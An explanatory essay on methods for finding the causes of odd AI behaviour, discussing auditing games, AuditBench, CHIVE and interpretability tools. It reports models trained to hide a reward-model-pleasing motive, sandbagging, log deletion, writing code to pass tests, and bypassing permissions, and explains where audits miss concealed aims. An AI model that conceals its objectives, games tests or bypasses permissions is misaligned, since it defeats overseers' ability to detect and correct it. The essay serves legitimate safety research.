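In 1890, the geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that scientists grow attached to their theories like parents to a child. He recommended working with several hypotheses at once, so that none becomes the favourite. Tweney's and Anderson's experiments both suggest that this helps, but Chamberlin's method can't supply an explanation that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't require anyone to test the hypotheses on the list.

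John Platt added that requirement in 1964 in a method he called strong inference. Scientists should list alternative hypotheses, design and run an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. The harmless log is such an experiment, but the clarified instruction is not, because the deletions could stop under either hypothesis. Strong inference works less well when a behaviour has several causes. If o3's sandbagging came from both confusion and concern about deployment, no experiment could have excluded either, so investigators need to estimate how much each contributes.

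In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. If the agent had deleted its log on purpose, the confusion hypothesis would still have passed the test with the clarified instruction 60% of the time, but the test with the harmless log only 10% of the time. This standard doesn't require starting odds, so it is useful when people can't agree on them. But a test may be severe against one error and not another. If the real cause had been tidying, the confusion hypothesis would have passed the harmless-log test 80% of the time.

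Registering predictions in advance prevents HARKing. Investigators can't do this for an anomaly that has already happened, but they can for every follow-up experiment. They can record what each rival explanation predicts and which result would make them give up their own. Summerfield and colleagues note that some studies of scheming have begun to register parts of their analysis. The exchange about o3 had some of the same benefit, since the researcher had said what would count as strong evidence before seeing it. However, registration doesn't make a weak test stronger. If investigators registered the prediction that a clarified instruction would stop the deletions, and it did, the odds would still only move from 4:1 to 6:1.

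*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also recommends combining lines of evidence that do not share confounds. Suppose an innocent model passes each of three tests 90% of the time and a scheming model passes each 30% of the time. If the results are independent, the likelihood ratio for passing all three is:

0.9³ / 0.3³ = 0.729 / 0.027 = 27

But suppose a scheming model recognises that it is in a simulation 30% of the time, and passes all three tests when it does and none otherwise. The ratio falls to 0.729 / 0.3, or about 2.4. Three tests in the same simulation may be hardly more informative than one. Even methods that look as different as a prompt edit, a study of activations and a retraining experiment would share this weakness if they all relied on that simulation. Records from real use would add more than a fourth test of the same kind.

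### A risky prediction about grokking

In 2021, Power and colleagues reported that a small network can learn its training examples perfectly but fail on new ones for a long time, then suddenly get those right too if training continues. Researchers call this grokking, and by 2023 they had proposed many explanations for it, including spikes in the training loss, very large initial weights and random drift between equally good solutions.

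*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that two kinds of circuit compete in the network. The network learns a memorising circuit faster, but a generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which gradually shifts the network towards the generalising circuit.

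Like the rival theories, this one explained a known result, but Varma and colleagues also used it to predict something nobody had reported. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, whereas a generalising circuit can handle new examples without changing. There should therefore be a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient, and below it weight decay should favour memorising. A network that has already grokked should then lose its ability to generalise if training continues on a small enough subset of the same data.

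Varma and colleagues called this "ungrokking" and predicted that it would happen abruptly near the critical amount of data, whatever the strength of the weight decay. They tested the prediction on networks that added two numbers and gave the remainder after dividing by 113. Accuracy on examples outside the smaller dataset fell from very high to almost zero within a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost overlapped. The theory could easily have failed this test, and rival theories gave no obvious reason to expect such a result.

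They also predicted that, near the critical amount of data, a network might settle on a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did so. This prediction was less risky because the theory also allowed one circuit to dominate completely, so finding no mixtures would not have refuted it.

Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation was incomplete, because networks can also grok without weight decay, and suggested that some other pressure in training might favour the same circuits. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) later cited experiments in which networks grokked without weight decay while their weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights, increased. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that without weight decay, grokking sometimes starts and then stops because rounding errors reduce many examples' learning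 signal to zero. Weight decay may therefore help partly for a reason unrelated to efficient circuits.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and say that their experiments refute the link with weight decay. They trained networks on only 20% of the data, less than the critical amount, while also teaching them to imitate a network that had grokked a similar task. The networks generalised even without weight decay, and their weight norms rose. This shows that grokking does not require shrinking weights. The result is weaker evidence against a critical amount of data, because imitation gave the networks information that the examples did not contain. Without imitation, they failed to generalise with or without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues' theory would predict.

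Ungrokking is still a real effect that any replacement theory has to explain. The 2023 theory's successful prediction of it is good evidence that the balance between memorising and generalising depends on the amount of data. It is much weaker evidence that small weights are the only reason a network prefers one circuit, since any other pressure against memorising that grew with the amount of data could also produce ungrokking.

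Research on the weight norm itself shows how a regular pattern can seem to confirm the wrong cause. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width grokked at similar weight norms, although some took much longer than others to get there. It took this as support for a threshold that the norm has to fall below. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the idea by holding the norm at different levels throughout training. The networks grokked at every level within the range tested, but took longer at higher ones:

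T ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

Here T is the time to grok and ρ is the norm divided by its usual value at grokking. Holding the norm 10% above that value roughly doubles T. The relationship changes in networks with layer normalisation, a common step that rescales activations. But in the networks that Truong and colleagues studied, the supposed threshold was only the level that the norm had usually reached by the time the networks grokked.

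## How often do investigators find the cause when the answer can be checked?

Researchers usually can't look up the true cause of a surprising behaviour, so they also test their methods on cases where they can check the answer. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Researchers can also test whether an investigator can predict how behaviour that nobody planted will change when somebody edits the prompt. Tools for reading activations have looked considerably better in some auditing games than in tests on behaviour that nobody planted.

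### A model with a hidden motive

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game. They had trained a model to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, including things users would not want. A reward model is a program that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from invented documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others could do damage, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing why. An investigator would see dozens of apparently unrelated oddities and have to find the one objective behind them.

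VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that four teams looked for the model's motive. The three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the motive. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed despite extensive efforts.

One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message. Anthropic had trained the model to hide its objective when writing the assistant's messages, but not when writing the user's, and the messages it wrote as the user sometimes revealed it. Investigators also used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model was considering its objective, even during innocent requests.

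Four teams are too few to show how much access matters. If access had made no difference, the team with the least access would still have been the one that failed a quarter of the time. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams had both. Later experiments suggest the data were crucial. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents could win the same game with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but not with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way of searching the training data.

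### Agents on the same model

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start fresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools succeeded at Anthropic's game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, as Wason's students did. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

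Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a harder version in which agents could not see the training data, and trained their interpretability tools only on general text. With natural language autoencoders, the agents found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Without the autoencoders, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found this identified as a known bias of reward models in descriptions of the model's activations.

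This was a real improvement, but the setup helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had started the autoencoder from a copy of the altered model, so it already contained some knowledge of the Oxford documents. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an investigator who chose that layer would probably have missed the motive. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change favoured the kind of tool they were testing.

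Even with the better tool, at least 85% of attempts failed. If an audit finds a hidden motive 15% of the time when one exists and never raises a false alarm, an audit that finds nothing should lower the estimated probability of a hidden motive from 50% to only about 46%.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could also search the later training data. Agents with all the data seemed to assume that the problem must come from later training, and spent most of their time looking there. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

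### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

A method that works on one planted flaw may fail on another. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses models with 14 different planted behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another agrees with users who are wrong, and another becomes much more excitable as a conversation goes on.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess to it. Some learned only from examples of keeping the secret, while others also learned from examples of confessions to avoid. This gave 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B.

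An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. These are some of its average success rates:

| What the agent could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus the opening words of the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
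| Chat, plus any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus records of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools only changed how the agent prompted the model. Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. These tools made the agent slightly less successful on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

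The agent's success depended about as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, but only 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with ordinary chat, and none of the 12 improved its success by more than 2.1 points.

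### When evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. One reason was that the agent often didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could give the model raw text to continue, it never did. The helper model solved this problem by writing many varied prompts and running them all.

Some tools misled the agent. Steering models towards honesty often made them falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the agent followed these leads. After reading Petri's records, the agent questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of the runs where it read them, it used its questions to test ideas from the records, such as self-preservation, which it hardly ever raised with chat alone.

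The agent also failed to draw the right conclusions from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that kind of cheating. Petri's records clearly described another model becoming more excitable as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

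The scoring was generous in one way, because the agent could submit ten guesses and succeed if any one was right, while a company repairing a model needs to know which guess to believe. But Haiku 4.5 is a relatively small model, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools.

All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a normal model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing methods on three saboteurs and two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. With only five models, though, the Wilson intervals allow a true detection rate as low as 44% and a false-alarm rate as high as 66%. The saboteurs were also not trained to conceal what they were doing,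 so the test provides little evidence about a model that hides its sabotage.

### Oddities that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to study natural behaviour on a large scale. It mainly uses real conversations between people and chatbots, and works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows that behaviour.
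3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout, so the agent can't change what counts as the behaviour to suit its explanation. A complete investigation costs about one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

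In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a piece of animation code. The code contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, leaving the calculation unchanged, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The agent's other experiments help to show why:

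| Version of the prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the code | 93% |
| A comment explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| The user asks Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Parameters renamed `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
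| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |

The agent concluded that Gemma relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. The evidence for this is strong. Names that suggest limits produced more mistakes than neutral ones, and the mistake was common only when both names suggested limits. Testing the function alone also ruled out the surrounding code as the cause.

Another of the agent's conclusions is less convincing. The agent rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug in order to seem helpful, because asking for bugs did not eliminate the mistake, but it did halve the error rate. Perhaps the request made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully, in which case the names were not the only thing that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agents' explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured results of the edits as the correct answers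 in their tests.

### Do tools for reading activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test three tools. Each question paired a behaviour and an edit with the claim that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept only clear cases, in which the rate had changed by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

A second agent read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could do this with the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These are the AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5:

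| Predicting model | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predicting models, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also didn't help when the researchers studied a second model or allowed more uses of each tool. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

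The main reason seems to be that the tools described what was in the activations but not what caused what. For example, a description might mention the parameter names and the wrong range, but the agent could already see both in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. A natural language autoencoder explicitly connected the edited feature with the behaviour for only three of them. Less direct clues were more common, but adding them to the prediction from the transcript improved AUROC by only 0.001.

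The tools did change the agent's conclusions, sometimes for the better. Gemma once wrongly explained an odd expression in some automatically reconstructed code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The agent first attributed this mistake to the surrounding code. But the descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned compiler optimisation, not reconstructed code, so the agent correctly predicted that Gemma would make the same mistake when given the expression alone.

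In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The agent had answered correctly when it had only the transcript.

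Overall, the tools made the agent more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% when the edit had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% when it had one.

### Could somebody have guessed the cause anyway?

A tool might still suggest an explanation that nobody had thought of, even if it can't show which explanation is right. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four cases from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the Russian replies and the tool that returned 492. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without mentioning the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Both models had finished training before the findings came out.

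In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the 492 case, it was their first guess every time. The researchers wrote the descriptions already knowing the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that current models can often come up with the right hypothesis, and that choosing between hypotheses is harder.

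Asking a model about its own behaviour doesn't make the cause easier to find. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted just as well. The original models had apparently learned general patterns in their behaviour rather than drawing on private knowledge of their own computation.

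A visible chain of thought did not always reveal the cause. One user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from first place in the list to last, the model chose it in only four of 30 answers.

### What the CHIVE result leaves open

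Nobody needs a tool for the task in this experiment, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. Investigators use these tools on questions that a simple edit can't answer, such as whether a model suspected a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that poor results on checkable questions are a bad sign for the harder ones, but they accept that the two may differ. Most of CHIVE's cases are simple mistakes or odd choices, whereas a more elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer signs in the activations.

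The agents could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. Their findings therefore aren't evidence against those methods. The cause might also be visible in a model's weights or circuits but not in its activations, or it might be in the activations but current tools can't extract it.

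CHIVE also leaves out many of the anomalies that worry developers most, such as an agent deleting its logs once in 200 sessions. It includes only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of answers, because measuring anything rarer would take many more runs.

### Why planted flaws are easier to find

Planting a flaw usually means training a model intensively on one narrow subject, which can affect the model even when the subject doesn't come up. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured this in 33 models with planted behaviours or false beliefs. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts, then averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

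δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. When the researchers converted the difference into words, they got "stocks", "options" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice. When they used the difference to steer a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke with what looked like a cake recipe. An agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models.

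Planted behaviour can also leak into ordinary text. Researchers can have an altered model continue thousands of random openings, then list the continuations to which it assigns a high probability and the original model assigns a low one. The planted behaviour often appears near the top of the list, even when it should occur only in special circumstances. An agent with such a list found 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than with any tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. An investigator can therefore do very well on these models without a method that would expose a model that consistently hides its aims.

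In an auditing game, an investigator can look for a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a conversation about omelettes. This shortcut isn't available in CHIVE's cases. The cause of Gemma's mistake was two words in the prompt, so finding them in the activations gave the agent no new information.

Auditing games also differ in that investigators usually have to discover what is wrong with a model, whereas CHIVE's agents already know the behaviour and have to work out what affects it. A tool that is good at the first task may be poor at the second. AuditBench also found only limited benefits from reading activations, even with planted flaws, so the contrast in results is less sharp than it may seem.

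Investigators probably find planted flaws more often than they would find the cause of a natural anomaly with the same tools, but some differences make the games harder. For example, AuditBench's models were trained to hide their planted flaws, while Gemma was not trained to hide its trouble with parameter names. Mixing general text into the training that plants a flaw can make the games more realistic. This mostly removed the traces that the training left in the model's activations, although it sometimes made the planted behaviour harder to teach.

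### Judging a company's own explanations

Anthropic uses tools like these in the safety documents it publishes with its models. In their summary of the CHIVE research, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a typical finding, that a model which bypassed permissions saw doing so as a legitimate strategy. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it not seen this as legitimate, which is a claim about cause and effect. The researchers recommend treating such claims as only suggestive when they rest on readings of activations, and testing them by changing the prompt or the activations wherever possible.

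They also point out that most of these case studies don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, outside readers can't tell how much the tool added. A company could provide it by having a second team read the transcript and write down an explanation before seeing the tool's output.
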